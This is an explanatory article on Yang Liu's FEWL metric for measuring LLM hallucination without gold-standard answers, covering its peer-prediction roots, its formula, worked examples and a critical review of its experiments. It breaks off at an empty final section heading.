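# Yang Liu on measuring LLM hallucination without gold-standard answers

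## Scoring answers when the correct answer is unknown

Yang Liu is a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who works on learning from data that contain mistakes. The computer science bibliography dblp lists this Liu as *Yang Liu 0018*, one of more than three hundred researchers with that name. In 2024, Liu and five co-authors, including first author Jiaheng Wei, proposed FEWL (Factualness Evaluations via Weighting LLMs), which scores the truthfulness of answers from a large language model (LLM) without needing the correct answers. FEWL compares an answer with those of other language models, gives some of these models more weight than others, and subtracts a penalty if the answer would fit many questions.

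Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*, use the word hallucination for an answer that is factually wrong yet seems convincing. Researchers normally measure hallucination with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that each come with a gold-standard answer, which is the correct or best answer, written or checked by people. They compare the model's answer with the gold-standard answer, often by semantic similarity, a score computed by another model for how close two texts are in meaning. Wei and colleagues object that gold-standard answers require paying people to write them, and that these people make mistakes.

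The FEWL paper reports that scoring 1,000 samples with FEWL costs less than $0.30, while a human evaluator is paid more than $16 an hour. Human scoring costs far more at any realistic speed. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need almost 17 hours to score 1,000 samples, at a cost of about $270.

*The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) illustrates these mistakes. It reproduces a transcript from a safety dataset by the AI company Anthropic in which the assistant explains how to prepare a Molotov cocktail, yet the transcript has the mildest harm rating on the scale. Liu also collected captions for a set of photographs from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found them clearly different from captions that experts had written under strict quality control. Neither example involves the answer key of a factual test. But Liu argues that a written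 answer is also a label, drawn from an almost unlimited set of possible labels. The same errors should therefore occur in written answers, and a long answer is harder to check than a yes or a no.

### Written answers, repeated answers and other models

Grading against reference answers is still common. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models. The model under test has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A grading model compares its response with the reference answer and sorts it into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A response of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement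 of uncertainty as not attempted.

From these classes the firm computes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Here *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of questions on which the model abstained. The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is much higher than the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. It measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the right answer.

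The difference is large for current models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. The rate applies to the remaining 42%, so Carbon gave about five false answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, had rates of 50%. Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the benchmark's main index, which is the number of correct minus incorrect answers per hundred questions. Together, its rate and score imply about 65 correct and 17 incorrect answers per hundred questions, which is more correct answers than Carbon gave but also more than three times as many false ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra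 and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, again at maximum effort.

The complaint about cost applies less to such a test, because an automated agent draws the questions from authoritative publications and Jackson and colleagues need people only for review and validation. The complaint about mistakes still holds. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the benchmark in October, the changes included revisions to "ambiguous or erroneous questions". The agent, rather than a person, may have made some of those errors, but either way a model can lose a point for a correct answer.

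One way to check an answer without an answer key is to ask the same model again. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) builds on the observation that a model well trained on a subject tends to repeat the same facts, while invented details change between responses. The researchers had GPT-3 write a passage, drew 20 more passages from it with the same prompt, and compared each sentence of the original with all 20. In one variant, a language model reads each new passage and judges whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's hallucination score.

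Manakul and colleagues still needed human labels to test whether the score tracks the truth. Annotators checked 1,908 sentences from 238 passages and found at least some false content in 73% of the sentences. SelfCheckGPT identified the false sentences considerably better than methods that use the model's own word probabilities. Because it measures agreement among samples, it misses a false answer that the model gives in all 20, which is likely to happen when a popular misconception is common in the training text.

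Wei and colleagues instead compare the model with other ready-made models, which they call reference LLMs. The reference LLMs' answers stand in for the gold-standard answer. An error that only the tested model makes then shows up as a disagreement, even if the model repeats it consistently, but an error that the reference LLMs share still goes undetected. Different reference LLMs are also right on different questions, and without an answer key it is hard to decide which of them deserve more weight on a given question.

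Wei and colleagues present FEWL as the first hallucination metric designed for benchmarks without gold-standard answers, a claim that holds only if read narrowly. A year earlier, Manakul and colleagues had presented SelfCheckGPT as the first method for detecting hallucinations without an external database in models whose inner workings the user cannot see. SelfCheckGPT also produces a score without consulting a correct answer. Wei and colleagues cite it but treat it as a different line of work because it relies on a model's own responses. That distinction is fair, and they can still claim that FEWL is the first metric for unanswered benchmark questions that weights other models' answers by their estimated expertise. In describing their experiments, however, they write more broadly that they know of no earlier hallucination metric without gold-standard answers. SelfCheckGPT is a counterexample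 unless a detector doesn't count as a metric. This broader claim also affected their main measurement experiments, which compared FEWL only with simplified versions of itself.

### Peer prediction and the route to FEWL

The problem of scoring reports without knowing the truth is older than language models. A company that pays people to label photographs cannot check every label, and a worker who knows this may label photographs without looking at them. Peer prediction methods address such cases by scoring a person's report on how it relates to other people's reports.

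In one example, a peer and a reporter answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, and the peer is right 90% of the time. The reporter's score is the rate at which their answers to the same question agree, minus the rate at which the reporter's answer to one question agrees with the peer's answer to a different question.

Suppose the reporter is also right 90% of the time and errs independently of the peer. On the same question, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With only two possible answers, they agree in either case, so they agree with probability 0.82. On different questions, each says "yes" half the time regardless of the other, so they agree with probability 0.50. The score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. A reporter who always says "yes" agrees with the peer half the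 time whether the questions are the same or different, and so scores 0.

Plain agreement would also have separated these two reporters, at 0.82 against 0.50. The subtraction matters more when one answer is common. If the truth is "yes" 90% of the time, the peer says "yes" to 82% of the questions, so the careful reporter and the one who always says "yes" both agree with the peer 82% of the time. After the subtraction, the careful reporter scores about 0.12 and the one who always says "yes" again scores 0. The method depends on the reporters making errors independently. In the original example, a reporter who copied the peer's answers, mistakes included, would score 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 and beat the careful reporter.

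Liu was publishing on peer prediction well before FEWL. dblp lists two papers on the subject with the computer scientist Yiling Chen in 2017 alone. The journal version of *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, by Liu, Juntao Wang and Chen, appeared in 2022, but a first version dates from 2018. A scoring rule rates a forecast once the outcome is known, while a surrogate scoring rule uses a substitute for the outcome.

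In 2020 Liu and Hongyi Guo, later a co-author of FEWL, published *Peer Loss Functions*, which is about training models rather than scoring people. A loss function is the quantity that training minimizes. The paper addresses training on noisy labels (labels that are sometimes wrong) when the error rate is unknown.

Wei and Liu also studied noisy labels in *When Optimizing f-Divergence is Robust with Label Noise* (2021). An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the score in the original peer-prediction example equals one. For the careful reporter in that example, the reporter's and peer's answers are "yes, yes" 41% of the time, "no, no" 41% of the time, and each of the two mixed pairs 9% of the time. If the answers were independent, each pair would occur 25% of the time, so every pair is off by 0.16. Half the sum of these gaps is the total variation distance,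 which is an f-divergence, and it comes to 0.32, the same as the score. For the reporter who always says "yes", the distance is 0. The practical form of FEWL also uses total variation.

Calling FEWL peer prediction for language models would overstate the link between them. Wei and colleagues instead name learning with noisy labels as a partial inspiration, since researchers in that field also have no ground truth against which to check imperfect annotations. Peer loss is one of three works they cite at that point, and they cite the f-divergence paper later to support the mathematics. Like peer prediction, FEWL subtracts agreement across questions from agreement on the same question. But peer prediction exists largely to give people a reason to report honestly, and a language model under test has no payment to gain.

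In two preprints from late 2024, Liu extends this interest in working without labels to other tasks. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, written with Jinlong Pang, Wei and others, corrects the ratings that language models assign to training data. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, written with Jean-Francois Ton and Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq, scores the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

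### Liu on human-labelled data

In the 2023 paper, however, Liu calls the suggestion that language models might make human labelling obsolete "at best, debatable and, at worst, a worrisome statement". The evidence at the time was mixed. One study had found ChatGPT better than Mechanical Turk workers at simple text classification. In another comparison, well-trained human annotators were more accurate than GPT-4 at telling positive reviews from negative ones, at 95.3% to 93%. These results are for 2023 models and would not settle the matter today.

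Liu's other argument, that the output of language models needs a separate auditing channel, has held up better. Human labels have established safeguards, such as spot checks, payment schemes that reward care, and automatic searches for errors. Machine labels are so cheap and quick that people may trust them without a comparable audit, and they are harder to audit because machines and people tend to make different kinds of mistakes. FEWL would partly automate the evaluation of open-ended answers, but Liu judged flawless automation of that task to be a long way off and a human evaluation pipeline to be crucial.

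In the same paper, Liu hopes that methods that learn with less human supervision can reduce annotators' workload, but warns that they "reduce trustworthiness and loosen risk control", partly because they require assumptions and prior knowledge. Liu's citations for that point include the peer loss and f-divergence papers, which the FEWL paper drew on eight months later.

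## How the FEWL score is computed

FEWL takes a question *x* and an answer *y* from the model under test and returns a number that should be higher for a more truthful answer. Wei and colleagues first ask each of the *N* reference LLMs the question, and write *h*ᵢ(*x*) for the *i*th LLM's answer. The remaining steps weight each of these answers and measure how much of *y*'s similarity to them is specific to the question.

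### Expertise weights

Wei and colleagues use wrong answers to weight the references without an answer key, because it is often easier to produce an answer that is certainly wrong than to recognize one that is right. They ask a language model such as GPT-3.5 for 25 intentionally wrong answers to the question, each paired with a corrected version that denies it. For example, if the question is what happens when you eat watermelon seeds, one wrong answer is that the seeds are poisonous, and its corrected version is that eating them will not poison you.

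A corrected answer is supposed to be true, but it is rarely the best answer, since it only rules out one mistake. The prompt also includes an instruction not to form it by merely adding the word "not", probably because a semantic similarity model can give a high score to two sentences that differ by one word, even if they contradict each other.

FEWL then computes a raw expertise score for each reference:

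*r*ᵢ = (highest similarity of *h*ᵢ(*x*) to any corrected answer) − (highest similarity of *h*ᵢ(*x*) to any wrong answer)

If a reference's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the closest corrected answer and 0.3 to the closest wrong one, its raw score is 0.5. If the two similarities were reversed, the score would be −0.5. Using the highest similarity rather than the average makes sense because an answer that repeats one myth about watermelon seeds will resemble one or two of the wrong answers and few of the others.

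Ideally, Wei and colleagues would query each reference model about whether its own answer agrees with each wrong and corrected answer, but this would take extra queries for every question. They compare the texts instead. One query produces all 25 pairs, and computing the similarities with a tool from the company Vectara takes about 30% as long as querying a language model.

The last step turns the raw scores into expertise weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

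λᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ) / [exp(*r*₁) + … + exp(*r*_N)]

Raw scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which are fairly close given how far apart the scores are. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, even a reference with the highest possible score gets a weight of only 0.79 alongside two with the lowest.

Wei and colleagues report much more uneven weights in a check on 100 questions from Truthful-QA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. GPT-4's weight was above 0.9 on 95 of the questions, while that of Flan-Alpaca, a much weaker model, was close to 0 on 93. For this check they used a "temperatured" softmax, which divides the raw scores by a constant before taking exponentials. A constant below 1 widens the gaps between the weights. Their published algorithm has no such constant, so anyone who follows it literally will give the best reference model less weight than it got in the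 check. The weights did put the models in the same order as human annotators, who ranked GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and Flan-Alpaca a distant third.

The weights depend on the quality of the list of wrong answers. If the model that writes the list has learned a myth as fact, it may offer the truth as a "wrong" answer and the myth as its correction. FEWL would then give more weight to the references that repeat the myth. A reference can also make a mistake that resembles none of the 25 wrong answers, and its raw score will not reflect that mistake.

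### The laziness penalty

Agreement with a trusted reference can still be weak evidence that an answer is correct. Wei and colleagues observe that a model with little knowledge of a question often answers with something loosely associated with the topic. In their example, a reference LLM is asked about the primary colors in the RYB model used in traditional painting and answers "Red, Green, and Blue" instead of red, yellow and blue. It gives the same answer about the RGB model used in digital screens, where that answer is correct. The repetition suggests that the reference does not know the topic well.

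To detect this, FEWL searches for the *K* questions whose text is most similar to *x* and collects the references' answers to them. Wei and colleagues exclude questions that are too close to the original, since two near-identical questions may well have the same correct answer. The laziness penalty for reference *i* is an average over the neighboring questions *x*₁ to *x*_K:

*p*ᵢ = (1/*K*) × [Sim(*y*, *h*ᵢ(*x*₁)) + … + Sim(*y*, *h*ᵢ(*x*_K))]

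Sim stands for semantic similarity.

The penalty makes sense only if neighboring questions usually have different correct answers. Wei and colleagues tested this on Truthful-QA, which has gold-standard answers. For each question, they found the ten most similar questions and asked GPT-4 whether the gold-standard answer to each was also a correct answer to the original. GPT-4 usually judged that it was not. This supports penalizing an answer that would fit the neighbors, at least on that benchmark. But GPT-4 judged correctness, whereas the penalty is based on similarity. The correct answer to the painting question, "red, yellow and blue", is wrong for screens but probably very similar to "red, green and blue", so the penalty lowers its score too.

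The formula also compares the tested answer *y* with the reference's answers to other questions, and it leaves λᵢ unchanged. This doesn't match the color example, which is about a reference that repeats itself, or Wei and colleagues' description of the penalty as a reduction in that reference's expertise. A formula that penalized repetition in this way would compare *h*ᵢ(*x*) with *h*ᵢ(*x*₁) and the reference's other answers, and lower λᵢ if they were alike.

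The difference matters if the reference is an expert. Suppose it answers both color questions correctly, and the tested model answers "red, green and blue" to the painting question. This matches the reference's answer about screens, so the penalty is high even though the reference was not lazy. If instead a lazy reference answers "red, green and blue" both times and the tested model correctly answers "red, yellow and blue", the reference keeps its full weight and the correct answer loses credit for disagreeing with it.

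The formula uses the subtraction from peer prediction, which removes the agreement that an answer would get on other questions anyway. This is sensible when the aim is to score *y*. It also fits the result Wei and colleagues got when they replaced the neighbors with random questions, where accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. If the penalty worked mainly by detecting references that are lazy about a topic, random questions should have lowered accuracy.

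In one of the paper's examples, the penalty corrects a wrong ranking. The question asks for the most common use of opt-in e-mail marketing. The correct answer is a newsletter sent to an advertising firm's customers, and the false one is about creating viral messages for people with high "social networking potential". The false answer scores higher without the penalty (0.602 to 0.398), but the penalty puts the correct answer ahead (0.522 to 0.478). The false answer reads like a description of viral marketing, so it would suit a neighboring question better.

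### The full formula

FEWL combines the two parts as follows:

FEWL(*y* | *x*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ [ *g*\*(λᵢ × Sim(*y*, *h*ᵢ(*x*))) − *f*\*(*g*\*(*p*ᵢ)) ]

Here Σᵢ means adding up over all the references. In practice, Wei and colleagues use *g*\*(*v*) = ½ tanh(*v*) and *f*\*(*u*) = *u*, which gives:

FEWL(*y* | *x*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ [ ½ tanh(λᵢ × Sim(*y*, *h*ᵢ(*x*))) − ½ tanh(*p*ᵢ) ]

The function tanh is close to *v* itself for small *v* and flattens out towards 1 for large *v*.

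These functions come from a method of estimating an f-divergence from samples. As in peer prediction, the method uses matched pairs of answers, which belong to the same question, and mismatched pairs, which belong to different questions. The estimate is the average of a function *g* over the matched pairs minus the average of *f*\*(*g*) over the mismatched pairs. On average, no permitted *g* gives an estimate above the true divergence, and the best choice, called *g*\*, gives the true value.

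For total variation, the best *g* is ½ for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than it would by chance, and −½ for any pair that occurs together less often. In the yes-or-no example of peer prediction, identical answers get ½ and different answers get −½, so the careful reporter again scores 0.32.

Nobody knows how often two free-text answers should occur together by chance, so FEWL needs a substitute for this *g*. It uses ½ tanh(*v*), which also appears in *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), a method for training models that generate images and other data. The formula keeps the result between −½ and ½, as total variation requires. But *f-GAN* applies it to the output of a neural network trained to make the estimate as large as possible, whereas FEWL applies it to a ready-made similarity score. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0 and 0.38,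 so it is never negative, even for unrelated answers. I would therefore read the practical score as roughly half the difference between weighted agreement and the penalty, not as an accurate estimate of a divergence.

In *When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise*, Wei and Liu had already recommended fixing *g* in advance when training classifiers. They form the mismatched pairs by taking inputs from one random batch and labels from another. They also prove that, for total variation with two classes, label errors only multiply the score by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so the best classifier stays the best. For the other divergences they study, label errors can also add a bias.

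In the yes-or-no example, the careful reporter would get 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if scored against the truth. The peer is wrong on 10% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and 10% of those whose answer is "no", so scoring against the peer multiplies this by 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, which gives 0.32. However, the proof is for labels from a fixed list, with errors that depend only on the correct label. Language models' written answers may not meet these conditions.

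### A worked example

The similarities in this example are invented. Two references have raw expertise scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A true answer has a similarity of 0.9 to the expert's answer and 0.3 to the other reference's answer. For a false answer, the similarities are 0.3 and 0.9. Both answers have a similarity of 0.2 to every answer to a neighboring question, so the penalty is ½ tanh(0.2) = 0.099 per reference.

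For the true answer, the agreement terms are ½ tanh(0.73 × 0.9) = 0.289 and ½ tanh(0.27 × 0.3) = 0.040. Subtracting 0.099 from each and averaging gives a score of about 0.066. For the false answer, the agreement terms are 0.108 and 0.119, which give a lower score of about 0.015. With equal weights, both answers would score 0.044, so the difference comes entirely from the expertise weights.

The table adds two harder cases. A mistaken reference gives an answer that reflects the false belief, with a similarity of 0.3 to the true answer and 0.9 to the false one.

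| References | Weights | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, one mistaken | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.066 | 0.015 |
| One expert, one mistaken, equal weights | 0.50 each | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Two mistaken | 0.50 each | −0.024 | 0.112 |
| One expert, three mistaken | 0.48 and 0.17 each | −0.029 | −0.022 |

When both references are mistaken, the false answer scores 0.112 and the true answer scores −0.024. The false answer also scores higher than the true answer did when one reference was an expert, so a high score doesn't show that the references knew the subject. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that at least one reference needs some expertise for FEWL to be reasonably accurate, and write that if none has any, the problem is "perhaps unsolvable".

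The softmax makes such cases harder to notice because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. Two references with raw scores of −0.5 get the same weights as two with raw scores of 0.5. A negative raw score means that a reference's answer is closer to a known falsehood than to any correction. It would be useful to know when every reference has a negative score, but the weights don't show this. A user could keep the raw scores and have a person check those questions.

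One expert is also not always enough, and whether it is can depend on the softmax temperature. In the last row of the table, the expert has a raw score of 0.5 and each of the three mistaken references has −0.5. FEWL correctly gives the expert the largest weight, but the other three have slightly more combined, so the false answer scores slightly higher than the true one. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 0.25 before the softmax would raise the expert's weight to about 0.95, and the true answer would then score higher.

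### The number of references

The weights add up to 1, so each reference's weight tends to shrink as more references join. In the practical formula, the weight multiplies only the agreement term, and every reference still contributes its full penalty. Since ½ tanh(*v*) is close to *v*/2 for small values, the score is roughly

(1/2*N*) × [weighted average agreement − *N* × average penalty]

The penalty thus counts about twice as much with two references as with one, and about five times as much with five. For example, an answer with a similarity of 0.9 to every reference's answer and 0.2 to the answers to neighboring questions scores 0.259 with one reference and −0.010 with five equally weighted references.

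This can change a ranking only if the competing answers have different penalties, which they don't in the worked example. Suppose a true answer has a similarity of 0.9 to every reference's answer and 0.4 to the neighboring answers, perhaps because it uses the vocabulary of the topic. A false answer has similarities of 0.5 and 0.2. With one reference, the true answer scores 0.168 and the false answer 0.132. Adding two references with exactly the same similarities, and weighting all three equally, provides no new evidence against the true answer, but its score falls to −0.044, below the false answer's −0.016.

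The version of FEWL that Wei and colleagues analyze mathematically avoids this problem because it computes the whole score for each reference, agreement minus penalty, before multiplying by the weight and adding up. The scores in the last example would stay at 0.168 and 0.132 however many such references one added. In the worked example with one expert and one mistaken reference, the true answer would score 0.202 and the false one 0.104, the same order as under the practical formula but with about twice the gap. Wei and colleagues call the practical formula an "empirical proxy" for the theoretical one, but the two can rank the same pair of answers differently. With the practical formula, scores are comparable only between runs that use the same number of references.

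## What the experiments found

Wei and colleagues published their results in 2024, and the models they used, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now far behind the best ones. The absolute numbers are therefore a poor guide to how FEWL would perform today. Comparisons between versions of FEWL are more useful because they show how much each part of the method adds. The baseline in most tests is a stripped-down version that takes one answer from one reference LLM and measures its similarity to the tested answer, without expertise weights or a laziness penalty.

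### Correct and hallucinated answers in CHALE

For the main test, Wei and colleagues built a dataset called CHALE (Controlled HALlucination-Evaluation) from Google's Natural Questions, a large set of questions with short and long answers. A correct answer in CHALE is a short answer followed by a sentence of detail from the long one. They made hallucinated answers by swapping in material from similar questions. For example, when the question is who played Mantis in the second *Guardians of the Galaxy* film, the correct answer names Pom Klementieff and the hallucinated one names Karen Gillan.

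The test covers 940 questions and measures how often the correct answer scores higher than the hallucinated one. Guessing would give 50%. With GPT-4 as the reference, the baseline reached 65.9% and FEWL reached 73.2%. With GPT-3.5, the baseline reached 62.9% and FEWL reached 70.4%, so FEWL with the weaker model did better than the baseline with the stronger one.

To save time, however, the researchers asked a single reference LLM for several different answers instead of asking several LLMs. They therefore used the expertise weights only to compare answers from the same model, and did not test the harder task of choosing between models.

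The table gives the results with GPT-4. In the last column, random questions replace the neighboring ones in the laziness penalty.

| Version of the score | Neighboring questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no penalty (baseline) | 65.88% | 66.38% |
| One answer, penalty | 68.95% | 69.15% |
| Several answers, no penalty | 67.89% | 68.82% |
| Several answers, penalty, equal weights | 69.86% | 72.77% |
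| Several answers, penalty, expertise weights (FEWL) | 73.18% | 73.32% |
| Several answers, penalty, weights based on the true labels | 73.45% | 73.60% |

With neighboring questions, using several answers adds 2.0 points to the baseline, the penalty adds another 2.0 and the expertise weights add a further 3.3. Weights based on the true labels are only 0.3 points better, so estimating the weights without labels works almost as well on this test. But even the true-label weights leave more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, and better weighting is unlikely to fix that.

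With random questions, the expertise weights add only about half a point, which is too little to rely on. The two versions without a penalty don't use other questions, so each should score the same in both columns, yet one differs by 0.9 points. With GPT-3.5, the gain from the weights also falls, from 3.5 points to 0.9. Using random questions and equal weights would therefore give nearly the same accuracy as full FEWL, without generating wrong answers.

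On CHALE, adding the penalty to the one-answer baseline gains 3.1 points with neighboring questions and 2.8 with random ones. The difference is small even though CHALE's false answers contain material from similar questions, which should give neighboring questions an advantage.

The dataset also has half-hallucinated answers, which are either wrong but informative or correct but uninformative. The correct answer beat fully hallucinated and half-hallucinated answers about equally often, at 73.2% and 72.7% with GPT-4 and 70.4% and 70.5% with GPT-3.5. One would expect a clear gap, since Wei and colleagues treat hallucination as a matter of degree. One likely reason for the lack of a gap is that the short answer averages under 5 of the roughly 34 words, so the similarity mostly reflects the sentence of detail.

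Some labels in CHALE also look wrong. For the question about opt-in e-mail marketing, one answer labeled hallucinated is "mail collection boxes" followed by an accurate sentence about signing customers up for a newsletter. By the dataset's definition, that answer is half-hallucinated.

### Truthful-QA and HaluEval

Truthful-QA labels its answers as best, good or bad. Wei and colleagues counted how many "best" answers got the highest score. With GPT-4, the count was 202 for FEWL and 178 for the baseline, and with GPT-3.5 it was 187 and 172. Replacing FEWL's expertise weights with equal weights lowered its count by nine, to 193, with GPT-4 and by four, to 183, with GPT-3.5.

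The table of results gives counts but not the number of questions tested. The full benchmark has 817 questions, so a count of 202 would be 25% of them. Guessing would find the best answer about 408 times in 817 if each question had only two answers, the best one and the first bad one, which are the only two mentioned in the description of the test. The test must have used fewer questions or compared more answers, and readers can't convert the counts into an accuracy without knowing which.

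A "best" answer is not always a good target either. Wei and colleagues themselves criticize the benchmark's entry on which detectives live on Baker Street in real life. The entry labels "I have no comment" as the best answer, and the statement that no known detectives live there only as correct. Any score that ranks the more informative answer first is therefore marked wrong on this question.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) later audited Truthful-QA in *BenchMarker* and found 47% of its questions online, word for word, so reference LLMs may have seen the answers during training. This is a serious problem for testing FEWL, because the method is meant for questions that nobody has answered yet, and results on well-known questions may be too optimistic.

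The wording of an answer can also indicate whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features, such as length, hedging words and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Negation was the most useful feature because many of the questions are about myths, which the correct answers often deny.

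FEWL's corrected answers are denials too, so a reference LLM that phrases its answer as a denial may get a higher expertise weight partly because of the wording. This would usually favor the truth on Truthful-QA, but it would help little with a question such as who wrote a certain book.

Wei and colleagues also cite results on HaluEval as evidence that FEWL works, but this dataset has an even stronger surface cue. Each item in its question-answering set contains a background passage, a question, a right answer and a hallucinated answer. A language model wrote the hallucinated answers, which average 11.2 words, against 2.3 for the right ones. When Namjoo and colleagues applied their six-feature classifier to this set, it had an AUC of 0.973, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen hallucinated one about 97% of the time. Because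 a method that has no information about the questions can separate right from hallucinated answers almost perfectly, a high score on this set is weak evidence that a metric measures truth.

The problem was known before FEWL. *Chainpoll* (2023), which proposes another hallucination detector, left HaluEval out of its tests because of the difference in length and warned that success on it would not carry over to naturally occurring hallucinations. That may be slightly too strict, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers also tend to be longer when models answer questions ordinarily. Length is therefore a real clue to some extent, though it does not measure truth.

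FEWL does not explicitly reward short answers, but semantic similarity is sensitive to length. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the question is how many episodes the second season of *Breaking Bad* had, and the reference answer is a long paragraph about the season. The correct reply, "13 episodes", gets a similarity of 0.366, while a sentence about the broadcast dates gets 0.792. If the reference answers are short, the bias probably reverses and favors HaluEval's short correct answers. CHALE is the better guide because its correct and hallucinated answers are almost equally long.

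In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), published in January, the researcher Alex Turner advised against using HaluEval at all. *CHORD* (2026), an October paper on detecting hallucinations by comparing models, still uses it as a test set, though the tested model writes its own answers and is not given HaluEval's hallucinated ones.

### Ranking models

FEWL can also rank whole models. Wei and colleagues gave five models a multiple-choice version of Truthful-QA with 737 questions. Each question had five options: the correct answer, two misleading ones, "none of the above" and "I don't know". Flan-T5-base was the most accurate, at 30.0%. Three other Flan models got between 24.2% and 25.6%, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came last with 19.5%. The FEWL scores, which ran from 0.040 down to −0.003, ranked the models in the same order.

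Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But random guessing would score 20%, so all five models were near chance and one was slightly below it. The three in the middle are 1.5 points apart, about the size of the sampling error for one model on 737 questions, so their order might well change on a different set of questions. The result is also weak evidence about strong models, which make fewer mistakes and are harder to tell apart.

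It is unclear which models served as references. The table's caption lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA, with accuracies of 51%, 83% and 89%. The text lists the same three, but its next sentence gives the references as flan-t5-large, flan-alpaca-base and flan-alpaca-large, which are among the five tested models. If the references were these flan models, FEWL compared three of the tested models partly with themselves. If the caption is right, every reference was far more accurate than every tested model, which makes the task easier than evaluating a new model that is better than the available references.

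TurnTrout showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice Truthful-QA without seeing the questions. Models that score between 20% and 30% evidently don't exploit such shortcuts, so this weakness in the format matters less here than it would in a ranking of stronger models.

In a test with written answers, Wei and colleagues took pairs of answers from two models and used GPT-4 as the only reference. The laziness penalty raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 60.1% to 64.6% for Flan-T5-base against GPT-3.5, from 60.7% to 63.1% for Flan-T5-large against GPT-3.5, and from 58.3% to 59.4% for the two Flan-T5 models against each other. These results are modest, since guessing would get 50%. The correct ranking was also based on semantic similarity, in this case to the benchmark's official correct and incorrect answers, so a quirk of the similarity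 measure could affect both the score and the standard for judging it.

### Reducing hallucination

A score that identifies good answers can also help select examples for a model to imitate. Wei and colleagues first tried this with prompts, using the 121 CHALE questions for which FEWL and the baseline ranked different answers highest. For each test question, they put the five most similar questions into the prompt, along with the answers that one of the two methods had ranked highest, and had GPT-3.5 answer the test question.

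GPT-4 rated the answers based on FEWL's examples better in 56.2% of cases, rated those based on the baseline's examples better in 19.0%, and rated the two equal in 24.8%. Human judges chose FEWL in 28.9% of cases and the baseline in 9.1%, and found no difference in 62.0%. The table's caption describes these figures as win rates over answers written without examples, but each row adds up to 100%, so the figures appear to compare FEWL with the baseline directly.

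For 121 questions, the percentages correspond to 68 wins and 23 losses for FEWL according to GPT-4, and 35 wins and 11 losses according to human judges. Excluding ties, FEWL wins about three quarters of the time with either judge. GPT-4 might favor certain styles of writing, but the human judges also preferred FEWL. However, the sample contains only questions on which the two methods disagree, so the benefit on ordinary questions would be smaller.

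More detailed answers can also introduce new mistakes. In one published case, GPT-3.5 was asked for the fastest running animal. With the baseline's examples, it just named the cheetah. With FEWL's examples, it added that the cheetah reaches 80 miles per hour, the speed that CHALE's correct answer gives for a fish, the black marlin.

The other experiment fine-tuned, or further trained, OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. The researchers split Truthful-QA into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained the model on the highest-scoring answer to each training question. GPT-4 then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's.

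| Method for choosing the training answers | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| Baseline with GPT-3.5 | 61.4% |
| Baseline with GPT-4 | 66.7% |
| FEWL with GPT-3.5 | 70.4% |
| FEWL with GPT-4 | 71.6% |
| True labels | 76.4% |

GPT-4 was both a reference and the judge in some of these comparisons. Training on answers that resemble GPT-4's own could produce a model that GPT-4 rates highly, whether or not it is more truthful. This cannot explain all of FEWL's advantage, because its lead over the baseline is larger with GPT-3.5 as the reference (9.0 points) than with GPT-4 (4.9 points). But a fifth of Truthful-QA is only about 163 questions, and Wei and colleagues dropped those on which GPT-4 was unsure or changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. The 4.9-point lead is therefore at most about eight questions.

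GPT-4 was told to choose the response that was more "helpful, truthful and harmless", so a win doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements. The training answers also came from the benchmark. FEWL replaced the labels that mark those answers as true or false, but the benchmark's creators had written the answers it chose from, including the true ones.

### Cost and later use

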